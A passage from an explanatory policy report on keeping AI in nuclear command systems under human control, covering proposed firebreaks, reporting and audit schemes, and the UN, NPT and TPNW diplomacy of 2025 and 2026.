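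Much of the current work concerns "firebreaks", barriers that prevent a system from taking a step towards nuclear use without human approval. The European Leadership Network, the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab are preparing a list of specific options under the network's *Firebreaks* project. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

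A rival would find a physical gap the most convincing firebreak. If no cable or radio link connects a warning computer to the launch equipment, a person has to carry the information across, and inspectors can look for a connection without reading any secret code. Kimball also proposes automated firebreaks, but these are harder to check because they depend on software or electronics that a state could alter. Neither kind prevents a person from passing on a wrong AI summary, and a firebreak on one path does not block another path that inspectors have never seen.

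Kimball also proposes that military officials report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear operations and limit the risks. A state could lie in its reports, but if it had to answer the same precise questions every year, it would have to keep the lie consistent with its budgets, job advertisements and testimony to parliament. A rival could also ask about any specific change in its answers.

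States could include a numerical safety target in these reports, such as the ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch proposed in War on the Rocks. A ceiling might help engineers compare designs, but, as with very low false alarm rates, nobody could watch a system long enough to confirm that it stays below the limit.

Independent audits would provide the strongest evidence on Kimball's list, but deciding who would carry them out is difficult. Domestic auditors with security clearances could examine the real system and might satisfy a parliament, but a rival would have little reason to believe them. The rival would believe its own inspectors, but the state would probably not admit them. A joint audit of one small part, such as the gap between the warning computers and the launch equipment, seems more realistic. States could begin with narrow declarations and technical talks, then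 let inspectors check a few physical firebreaks at launch sites.

### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and to ensure that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". States should tell relevant forums how they are doing this, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". The resolution does not provide for inspections or audits.

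The vote on the resolution was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. No nuclear-weapon state voted in favour, as Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, so China must have abstained. Mennesson and Harjani still think the resolution created a useful platform for further talks.

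The United States, Britain and France voted against a resolution that cites promises they had already made, so their votes are poor evidence that they plan to automate a launch. They may instead have objected to outside scrutiny. The American delegation said a companion resolution on military AI risked creating "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the vote on nuclear command as consistent with that view.

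The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed outcome, for the third time in a row. The American and Russian national reports both promised human control, but the conference could not turn these promises into a common commitment. Kimball blames the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states for removing any passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations. In October a UN committee adopted a Japanese-led resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons, which noted the conference's failure and had the support of 150 countries (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026).

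India told the same committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*. India also offered to turn some of its other nuclear commitments, including its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, into multilateral legal arrangements. The article mentions no such offer on human control.

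On 4 December 2026, at a conference, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Speakers at a linked forum had warned that AI could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis, Karim (2026) reported in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*.
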